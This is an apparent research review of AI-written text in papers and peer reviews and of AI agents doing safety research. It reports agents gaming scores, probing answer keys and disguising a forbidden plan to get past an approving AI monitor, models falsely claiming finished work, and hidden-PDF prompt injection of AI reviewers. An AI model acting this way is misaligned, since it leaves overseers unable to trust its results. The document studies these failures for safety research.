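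The higher thresholds are less reliable. When the organisers of the position track reduced the windows to about 100 words, the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, while the share scoring 50% or more fell only from 70.5% to 62.3%. Smaller windows avoid counting a whole page as AI-written because of one paragraph, but they also miss more AI text. With the smaller windows, ten papers that ChatGPT had written in full scored 91% on average. Most of these position papers very likely contained a lot of AI text, despite a rule that allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, but the estimate of how many were almost entirely AI-written depends on the window size.

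Disclosures would be a poor substitute for these methods. Saad and Ting found that 0.81% of astronomy papers from 2025 included a statement of language-model use, or one statement for about every 66 papers with a trace of AI. Almost all the statements gave grammar, clarity or language editing as the purpose. Some authors may have disclosed AI use on a journal's submission form, which a search of the published text would miss.

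### AI text in peer reviews

Liang and colleagues applied their estimator to the first reviews written after ChatGPT's release. They estimated that AI wrote 10.6% of the sentences in ICLR 2024 reviews. Their estimate for the previous year's reviews, written before the release, was 1.6%, though the true figure must have been near zero. The estimates for 2023 were 9.1% at NeurIPS, 6.5% at CoRL and 16.9% at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Reviews for the Nature family of journals showed no significant rise. AI text was more common in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and in those from reviewers who reported low confidence.

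By late 2025 the figures were much higher. Emi, writing for Pangram, ran the company's detector on about 70,000 reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions. It labelled 21% as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

Pangram sells AI detection, so outside checks are valuable. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares a rival detector with Pangram's on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's model classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and another 32% as human work that AI had refined. The rival classed 5% as AI-generated and 61% as refined. The detectors roughly agree on how many reviews involved AI at all (56% and 66%), but differ almost fivefold on how many were AI-generated. The AI-generated share matters more, because in those reviews an AI system may have replaced the reviewer's judgement.

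*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) identifies 58 cases in which authors at ICLR 2026 accused a particular review of being AI-generated. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated and only 2 as fully human. This is good evidence that Pangram catches blatant cases, but it helps little with the less obvious ones where the two detectors disagree, because authors complain about reviews with clear signs of AI use, such as invented citations. ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs only about those that both flagged as entirely AI-generated, which lowers the risk of false accusations but misses more AI-generated reviews.

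There are three measures of language model use in ICML 2026 reviews. The organisers assigned each reviewer one of two policies. One banned language models entirely, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for judging the paper or drafting the review. To catch violations, the organisers hid instructions in each PDF that told a model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. Kim and colleagues also ran samples of reviews through Pangram and, after the conference, anonymously surveyed 1,486 reviewers and area chairs.

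| Measure at ICML 2026 | AI banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who said they used a language model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written | 52% | 65% |

(The Pangram figures are for reviewers whom the organisers assigned to a policy at random.)

The hidden phrases gave almost no false alarms, but they caught only people who uploaded the paper to a model and kept the phrases in the review. The other two rows show how a ban affects what people admit. Where the rules allowed AI, the self-reported figure was higher than Pangram's, which makes sense because using a model to understand a paper may leave no trace in the review. Where the rules banned it, Pangram's figure was more than twice the self-reported one, most likely because reviewers concealed their use. The most conscientious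 reviewers may also have been the ones who answered the survey, which excluded people the organisers had already caught.

Of the reviewers allowed to use AI for some tasks, 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy forbade. About 15% had a model identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. Another 41% used one to check technical correctness, which the policy didn't mention.

### Effects on scores and content

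*The AI review lottery*, by Russo Latona and colleagues, examines AI-assisted reviewing at ICLR 2024. According to Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, the study found that at least 15.8% of the reviews were AI-assisted, that these reviews tended to give higher scores, and that the papers receiving them were more likely to be accepted. Emi found the same pattern in scores at ICLR 2026, and concluded that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews.

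Reviewers who are short of time or unsure of the subject may be more likely to use AI and also more hesitant to give a low score, which could explain the higher scores. Comparing reviews that people chose to write with or without AI can't easily separate this explanation from an effect of the AI itself.

The ICML experiment at least partly tested how allowing reviewers to use AI affects peer review. Among 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly assigned 1,686 to reviewers who had to work without AI. The two groups had nearly identical acceptance rates (27.0% under the ban and 26.5% for the others) and average scores (3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale). Reviews in the permissive group were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. An earlier experiment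 at NeurIPS had found that people give better ratings to reviews padded with useless text.

However, the experiment tested a ban that many reviewers ignored. Pangram classed about 59% of reviews as human-written for the papers moved to the ban and 37% for the rest, a difference of only 22 percentage points. Given the reported spread of scores, the two groups' average scores could plausibly differ by as much as 0.05 points. If the policy affected scores only through AI use that Pangram detects, scores in AI-involved reviews could still be about 0.23 points (0.05/0.22) higher than in human-written ones. A large effect on scores is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a modest one of the kind that Russo Latona and colleagues described.

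AI can also comment on reviews that people write. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 covering more than 20,000 reviews, Thakkar and colleagues sent some reviewers automated feedback on their drafts. Kim and colleagues report that 27% of those who received it revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who did not know which version they were reading judged them more informative. The average benefit therefore depends on the minority who revised. The trial is the best evidence that AI can improve reviewing, because it assigned the feedback at random and left the judgement with a person. However, a more informative review may not be better at finding mistakes, and in later interviews some reviewers raised concerns about fairness and accountability.

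In April 2026, Wu and colleagues published an analysis of what reviewers focus on, using 188,198 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS going back to 2016. A trained model labelled each sentence with one of eight topics, such as summary, clarity, originality, soundness or replicability. They used Liang and colleagues' method to identify reviews that AI had probably helped to write, and found that more of the sentences in those reviews summarised the paper and fewer discussed originality. Across the whole collection, reviews written since language models became common focused more on summary and surface clarity, and less on originality and replicability.

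Less attention to replicability would particularly harm safety research, where a result may inform a decision to release a model. The evidence that AI caused the shift is only moderate. Wu and colleagues used each review's wording both to judge whether AI had helped write it and to measure its content, so generic praise alone could make a review look AI-assisted. Less confident reviewers also use AI more, and they might write more summary and less criticism even without it.

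### Finding errors

A reviewer's most important task for safety research is to notice when a result is wrong. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026) tested whether language models do this by planting 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Some errors changed a number in the abstract so that it no longer matched the results. Others reversed a conclusion or misdescribed a figure. Alharbi checked that the rest of each paper still contained the evidence needed to spot the error. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large then reviewed the papers several times under different conditions.

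The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also instructed to check claims against the tables and figures. Results varied greatly by type of error. Pixtral-Large caught about two-thirds of invalid statistical claims, but with the ordinary request neither model found any cases where the text reversed the direction of an effect. In a safety paper, such a reversal could make a harmful training method look helpful.

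Access to the figures made the models worse at finding errors and more generous with scores. The models gave the unaltered papers average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10, whether human reviewers had rated them as clear rejections (3.4 on average) or clear acceptances (6.8). Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model had not received.

These results don't directly apply to the best current systems, because both models have freely available weights and were well behind the leading models by the time of the audit. Pixtral-Large also judged whether each review had found the planted error, including its own reviews, although a human check of 63 of those judgements confirmed 92% of them. The audit didn't test whether human reviewers would find the planted errors, and they may do no better. In an earlier conference experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, only one of 79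 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could find certain kinds of flaws. Li, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) that authors can also manipulate AI reviewers into giving better scores without improving the research.

Code review is a more promising use, partly because a bug is often easier to confirm than a flaw in an argument. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. Engineers and the checks in place at the time had missed all the bugs behind these incidents, so catching a third would be a substantial addition to existing checks. Anthropic gave no figure for false alarms, which determine how much time engineers waste on harmless code and how soon they start to ignore the warnings.

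The sample also includes only bugs that caused visible trouble. A bug in a safety evaluation may instead make a dangerous model look safe, so no incident follows and nobody looks for the cause. We can't infer from Anthropic's estimate how many of those bugs Claude would find, and an AI reviewer may share blind spots with the AI system that wrote the code.

### An estimate for safety papers

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much of the text in AI safety papers is written by AI. The closest figure comes from Elazar and Antoniak, who report an AI rate of 15.9% for papers that the online index OpenAlex labels "Safety Research". They do not show that this label means AI safety, and about 60% of the papers under it are surveys or position papers, which tend to contain more AI text than other papers.

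Much of the groundwork for a better estimate exists in a public list of AI safety papers. A language model screened the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, and classified 2,328 of them as AI safety research. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, when ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 safety papers. The full text of 954 of those 999 papers was available when checked.

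A researcher could apply Liang and colleagues' estimator to these papers in four steps:

1. Measure human word rates in papers accepted before ChatGPT's release.
2. Give several current models the methods and results of those older papers, have the models write the text, and measure the AI word rates in what they produce.
3. Test the estimator on mixtures with a known AI share, and on older safety papers that played no part in the first step.
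4. Apply it to the safety papers of each later year, and to a matched sample of other papers from the same conferences.

The matched sample is worth the extra work because any change in human vocabulary should distort both estimates in much the same way. The difference between safety papers and other papers would therefore be more trustworthy than either estimate alone. Sampling error would be a minor concern, since with 954 papers even a simple count of those with AI text would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points, far less than the gap between Saad and Ting's assumptions.

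Safety papers complicate these estimates in two ways. Many quote prompts and model outputs at length. That text comes from an AI system but is data, so the researcher would have to remove it before counting. Technical vocabulary can also distort the estimate. "Robust" is on Saad and Ting's list of words that models favour, but it is also the ordinary term in research on attacks that fool AI systems. That was the largest area of safety research at these conferences from 2020 to 2022, before studies of models' internal workings overtook it. A human baseline from those years would contain too many uses of "robust", so the estimator might miss some of today's AI text.

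Such an estimate would cover only part of the field. Conferences accept few papers on some subjects that matter greatly to AI companies. For example, the list has only nine papers, across all years, on controlling untrustworthy AI systems. A lot of safety work appears as preprints, blog posts and company reports such as system cards. The same estimator could run on those documents, but it would need a new human baseline, because companies published few comparable reports before ChatGPT.

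## How good is the research AI systems do on their own?

The share of a paper's text that AI wrote is a poor guide to whether its findings are right. To judge how well AI systems do research, we need cases in which they did nearly all of it and a competent person checked the result. There are several such cases in machine learning generally and two large ones in safety research.

### Sakana's AI Scientist

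Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced its AI Scientist in 2024. A user supplies a topic, and the system links many calls to ordinary language models to produce a finished machine-learning paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's four phases.

The system first builds a list of ideas in the chosen field, each with a reason for pursuing it and a plan for an experiment. It searches an online index of papers and drops ideas that look too similar to existing work. It then writes code and runs experiments. The newer version tries several programs, keeps the best and branches out again from there. It finishes the experiments with ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time to see which parts matter. The system then writes the paper section by section in a conference template, using its notes and charts, and searches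 for papers to cite. Finally, an "Automated Reviewer" combines five AI reviews into a decision to accept or reject.

Yamada and colleagues used this reviewer to compare versions of the system and found that newer models produced better papers. They consider it as good as human reviewers because both have a balanced accuracy of 66%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of papers the conference accepted that a reviewer also accepts and the share of papers it rejected that the reviewer also rejects. But reviewers with the same balanced accuracy can make opposite mistakes. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, while human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment made that mistake 17% of the time. This leniency makes the Automated Reviewer a weak check on a system that can produce papers in bulk.

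In 2025 Sakana also submitted three AI-generated papers to human reviewers at an ICLR workshop on disappointing results, which had a lower bar than the main conference. Nobody edited the papers, but people picked out the most promising outputs at each stage. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. Sakana withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed beforehand. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), that paper tested a way of keeping a small model's internal representations consistent over time and found that it did not work.

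The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each of Sakana's three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, one or none would have got in about 22% of the time, so we can't tell from the result whether they were worse than the average submission. Sakana's researchers judged that none of them was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

An independent test of the first version went worse. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked it for ways to make recommendation software use less energy. They had to supply a working experiment in a special format before it could start. Coding errors stopped 5 of the 12 experiments. The system labelled micro-batching, a well-established training technique, as a new idea. In one experiment meant to save energy, the reported accuracy improved but the computing power used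 also increased. Several manuscripts contained invented numbers. Yet each paper cost only $6 to $15 and took about 3.5 hours of human work. Beel and colleagues warned that a hurried reviewer might not realise that AI had written the papers.

The test used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current agents make far fewer coding errors. Other faults may last longer because they don't stop a program from running, and a paper can look sound despite them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) documents four such faults in systems of this kind: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance metrics, and selecting which results to report after seeing them.

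### Automated papers in bulk

Three hand-picked papers can't show how good a system's typical output is. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a fully automated system for 417 hours and released all 166 papers it finished, at a cost of about $1,120 each. They gave it nine starting topics and let it add others. AI safety and alignment was not one of the nine, but it became the largest added topic, with 13 papers.

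Volunteer reviewers, who could inspect the code and logs, rated 140 of the papers on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 meant good enough to accept. The standard was lenient and did not penalise short papers or negative results. The average rating was 3.2. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, only 2 reached that level. At $1,120 a paper, that is roughly $53,000 for each paper that averaged 6 across at least two reviews, not counting the reviewers' time. Reviewers also flagged integrity problems, such as invented citations and results that nobody could verify, in 39 of the 140 papers.

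*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for a system built at Google. The system started from 107 published papers, mostly from leading conferences, and beat the published method on 86 of them, by an average of 25%. Some of that gain may be luck, because the system tries many ideas and keeps those that beat the published score on the same benchmark. Even so, improving on 86 methods that experts thought worth publishing is a substantial achievement.

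The evidence that ScientistTwo also writes good papers is weaker. It rests on AI reviewers, including the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which scored the system's papers above the average paper accepted at ICLR. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, described below, the same tool recommended accepting early drafts of papers whose final versions human experts firmly rejected. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites another study in which 10 of 37 AI-generated manuscripts passed an automated review, but people then found fabricated or unsupported claims in some of those 10.

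Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required an AI system as the first author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference accepted 48 of 253 complete submissions. Papers whose human co-authors credited AI with at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances. This is weak evidence that human involvement improves papers, because the gap is between about seven accepted papers and the eleven expected from their share of submissions, which could easily be chance. The finding on references is firmer. About 56% of submissions cited at least one paper that an automated check could not find.

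Sakana itself now puts more emphasis on working with people. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) presents its new system, which can still run alone, but argues that fully autonomous agents explore too narrow a range of ideas and tend to make small improvements to what they already have. A paper that people wrote with the system's help was accepted at a 2026 conference on artificial life.

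### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In spring 2026, Anthropic set AI agents to work on how people could supervise systems smarter than themselves, a problem central to OpenAI's 2023 plan. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used a small model to stand in for the people and a larger one for the smarter system. In the main task, the small model labelled the better answer in pairs of chatbot answers, making many mistakes. The agents had to train the larger model to do better than the small one without any correct labels.

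The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Let W be the weak teacher's score on a test, C the score of the strong model when trained on correct labels, and S its score when trained without them. Then

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Suppose the teacher scores 60% on the test and the strong model could score 80% with correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the strong model also scores 60%, and a PGR of 1 means it scores 80%.

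Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, or 64.6% in this example. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97, or 79.4%, in five days. They worked 800 hours in total, and their computing and model usage cost about $18,000.

Each agent came up with its own methods, ran the experiments and posted its findings to a shared forum. One method compares each of the teacher's labels with the larger model's own prediction to estimate how likely the label is to be wrong, trains on the corrected labels, and repeats the process. The researchers suggested a different, deliberately vague starting point to each agent. Without these suggestions, the agents all settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still nearly tripled the human score. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because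 they couldn't run a small test of an idea before committing to it.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so one trained many copies of a model with different random settings, kept the copy that happened to score highest and built on it. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score rose. In a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but each time they closed a loophole, the agents found others.

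The 0.97 probably overstates how good the methods are, because the agents had tuned them against the test's scores. Results on new tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which is still about double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding.

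The researchers also tried one method at full scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It raised the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting one, which had scored 0.78. They suspect they implemented it poorly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the larger model's predictions. Nobody has yet shown that the agents' methods work at scale, though one failed attempt with one method doesn't rule it out.

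### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published an experiment with stronger safeguards and a broader target, in which agents tried to train ten bad habits out of small models. Five agents worked on each habit for up to 48 hours, and each method they tried got about 30 minutes of training on one high-end chip. Model usage cost about $4 an hour per agent, which came to less than $1,000 per habit, not counting the hardware.

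Three to five benchmarks measured each habit. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect result that the new method covered:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product), so they had to make progress on every benchmark. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, the ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be zero.

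| Habit | What the model did wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stated what it privately "knew" to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeyed instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complied with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Let a person's group shape its text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealed personal information | 57% |
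| Power seeking | Took harmful actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims its source did not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The improvements carried over to tests the agents had not worked on. For all ten habits, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also behaved better in almost all of the simulated conversations run with Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. But in the two cases where Chen and colleagues audited methods from across the rankings, a mid-ranked method did nearly as well as the top one. Much of the final improvement in leaderboard scores may therefore have had little effect on behaviour.

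The check for side effects was fairly loose. It rejected a method only if the trained model became clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, and at these sample sizes a drop of up to 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be noise, but noise alone would rarely lower all ten scores, so the fixes probably made the models somewhat worse at doing what users ask.

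### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety research $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the ten habits. Each had written a paper on at least one of the habits and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The team implemented the participants' 30 ideas and tested them in the same way. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven habits, and the agents overtook the people after 6.4 hours on average.

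Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The people wrote down an idea without ever seeing how it performed, while the agents saw a score after every attempt and made about 150 attempts per habit. On three of the seven habits, no human idea both passed the check on side effects and scored above zero. With even one trial run, researchers might have fixed some of those ideas.

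The agents' result is also biased upward because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the true value on average. The real size of the error isn't known, so we can't just subtract 8 points. Luck could raise the human result less, because there were only about four human ideas per habit and each had three training runs.

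A second comparison avoids the problem of people working without feedback. The team gave 30 groups of agents a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two did about equally well. This is compatible with the spring experiment, where different starting points helped a lot. Those starting points were meant to keep the agents from all trying the same thing, but in August, five agents that started from five different human ideas drifted back to similar methods within about 20 attempts. Neither experiment tested whether people are better than agents at choosing which problem to work on, since people chose it both times.

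A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others made training data that imitated the benchmarks, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI system that approved the code. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its habit, and none was the method the team reported. The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 made the final judgement and the agents were built on the same model. The team also notes that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

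In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit covering all ten habits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is much more encouraging than the spring trial on Sonnet 4, and the training needed only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that audit, so 65% may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

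### Research without a score

In both experiments, people defined a score for progress on a safety problem, and the agents could try hundreds of ways to raise the score. Much research can't be scored this way, because nobody can compute whether a question is worth asking or whether an experiment tests the idea behind it.

To test agents on work of this kind, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave them the central questions of two papers that were not yet public and asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results. One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when data in tables differ from the data a model is suited to. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional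 computing power.

Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty machines, but they made poor research decisions. The agent working on personas had planned to spend more than a day and a half comparing three methods, but committed to one after five hours. The other agent tried a few ideas on limited data and concluded that no approach of that type could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

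Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But a repeat of one project with a different company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) similarly found that when agents chose their own questions, AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality.

The agents in the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well on the ten alignment failures, so a lack of ability can't fully explain the difference. One likely reason is feedback. An agent training a model to be less deceptive learned after each attempt how much progress it had made, while an agent studying personas had no reliable way to tell whether another day on the same idea would be worthwhile. The standards also differed, since Chen and colleagues' methods had to improve on an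 untrained model, while these papers had to be good enough for experts to accept at a leading conference.

A score also has to be hard to raise without solving the problem. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize for a single prompt injection benchmark, the best method closed 71% of the gap there. On two other prompt injection tests, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. With a single jailbreak benchmark, agents could raise their score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

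### The comparison with mathematics

Mathematics provides a better check on AI research than any safety benchmark. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026).

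About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) by the Xena Project, which promotes such proofs. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so a mathematician can trust the result without trusting the model that produced it. People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that is much less work than checking a long proof. Readers have to find the mistakes in the rest of the papers themselves, and three withdrawals in one day are weak evidence of how many remain.

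Safety research has nothing comparable for its most important conclusions. A program can confirm that a model refused 98% of a fixed list of harmful requests, but not that the list covers the requests that matter or that the model would behave the same way once people rely on it. An AI system could produce 722 safety papers as quickly as 722 mathematics papers, but people would have to do far more of the checking.

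### The case for automating safety research soon

One argument for automating safety research soon is that AI companies will automate capabilities work anyway. If only capabilities work speeds up, safety researchers will have less and less time to study each model before a stronger one replaces it. Anthropic notes that its models already help build their successors and asks whether they can help alignment researchers in the same way.

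On this view, human effort alone will not keep up because there are too few researchers. Wen and colleagues write that the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Every hour a person spends on a well-defined problem is an hour they can't spend on vaguer, riskier questions that need human judgement. Agents can take over the well-defined problems, and a company can start thousands of agents at once. Even if each agent has worse intuition than a good researcher, running many cheap experiments might make up for it.

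The argument is persuasive for problems like the ten alignment failures. Even allowing for luck and an unfair comparison, agents found useful methods within two days for the price of a few hours of a specialist's time. Refusing that help would leave known faults in place for longer. If agents did this work, people would spend more of their time designing tests, which Wen and colleagues expect to become the main bottleneck.

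It is less persuasive for the vaguer questions, where the shortage of good researchers may matter most. Capability researchers can often measure progress quickly, so automation may speed up their work more than it speeds up safety research. Chen and colleagues raise this concern themselves. The most serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each test of a fix slow and expensive. Some failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet.

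Anthropic hopes the agents' own discoveries will help close this gap. Better ways for a weak teacher to train a strong model could help people train agents to judge fuzzy tasks, and those agents could then take on research that no benchmark measures. The plan depends on whether methods found using small models and tasks with clear answers also work on large models and tasks without clear answers. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 tested only the move to a larger model and found no measurable gain. The later work with Opus 4.8 went better, but it still relied on an audit that gave the agent a score.

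## Why might many AI-written results share one mistake?

A safety assessment draws on many studies, and their agreement is reassuring only if they could have gone wrong in different ways. If copies of one AI model carried out all the studies, they could all make the same bad assumption. The assessment could then give a wrong conclusion with high confidence, even though no AI system had tried to deceive anyone.

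### The UK AI Security Institute's argument

Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute make a detailed case for this worry in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people assess the next. Early agents write code and run experiments, and later ones take over more of the thinking. For each new agent, the programme must estimate the probability that the agent is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden aim. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the agent, which then helps assess its successor.

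Bowkis and colleagues consider what could go wrong with the plan if the agents are honest and the research appears to succeed. They set aside the possibilities that the agents sabotage the plan or that nobody finds a way to align the next agent.

Much of this research consists of fuzzy tasks. Unlike crisp tasks, such as proofs, they have no clear standard that experts can check results against. Some are still easy to judge. For example, people reliably recognise pictures of buses, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes something look like a bus. The argument concerns harder cases, in which human judgement errs in a consistent direction.

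One such task is deciding what an experiment implies about a model in real use. Researchers cannot put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests, weaker models and signals inside the network. They then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful model. Tasks that look well defined can require similar judgements. An agent that attacks a model to find its weaknesses has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

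Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to find AI mistakes harder to spot than human ones. An agent may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Training can also hide mistakes, because if people reward research that looks right to them, training removes only the errors they notice. Agents also produce more work than people can read carefully, and their later arguments may use concepts that people cannot follow.

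The evidence for this part of the argument is still thin. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which models faced impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. But the testers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible. Counting the mistakes that reviewers miss in ordinary research would require an independent way of finding them.

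Studies that are each sound can still support a false conclusion if someone combines them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each present evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of why agents behave as they do, so an error in that theory would undermine the evidence in all of them.

A made-up example shows how much a shared mistake can matter. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking that a model is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers then each report that the model passed a different test, one that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so the assessor should put the probability of scheming at about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all ten tests is wrong, in which case every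 model passes every test. A scheming model then passes all ten about 10% of the time, and the probability of scheming is about 9%. Ten more papers reporting passes on tests based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%.

An assessor who knew about the shared theory could allow for it, and a record of how each study came about would make some overlaps easier to find. Safety engineers already draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on others. But some overlaps are unknown, and the papers in a group can depend on each other even when no two of them appear related. Asking an agent to pick out a few key papers would leave less evidence to combine, but the assessor would then have to trust the agent's choice.

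The last step of the argument is that nobody can safely wait for the mistake to be discovered. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity, and the delay harmed nobody. A developer who wrongly concludes that an AI system is safe, however, may discover the mistake only after deploying it.

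This step is convincing for a system that could cause irreversible harm the first time it misbehaves. It is less convincing for weaker systems, whose faults developers can find in use and correct. Bowkis and colleagues identify a way honest automation could fail, but they do not estimate how likely the whole sequence is.

### Carlsmith on checking research

Some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they ask whether a score improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether an explanation fits the data and predicts new results. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue.

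Carlsmith counts most experimental alignment research as normal science, where people have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. He thinks it has advantages over biology or physics, because researchers can inspect a model's internal workings and repeat experiments at computer speed. He is more worried about conceptual work, where experts disagree for decades. An overall safety case is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk, and both Carlsmith and the institute's researchers identify this as a weak point.

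People can also judge research by how it was produced. A manager's code review may catch a programmer's accidental bugs but miss ones hidden on purpose. The review is still good enough if the manager has other reasons to believe the programmer is trying to do the job well. Such reasons are harder to find for an AI agent, so the work itself needs closer checking.

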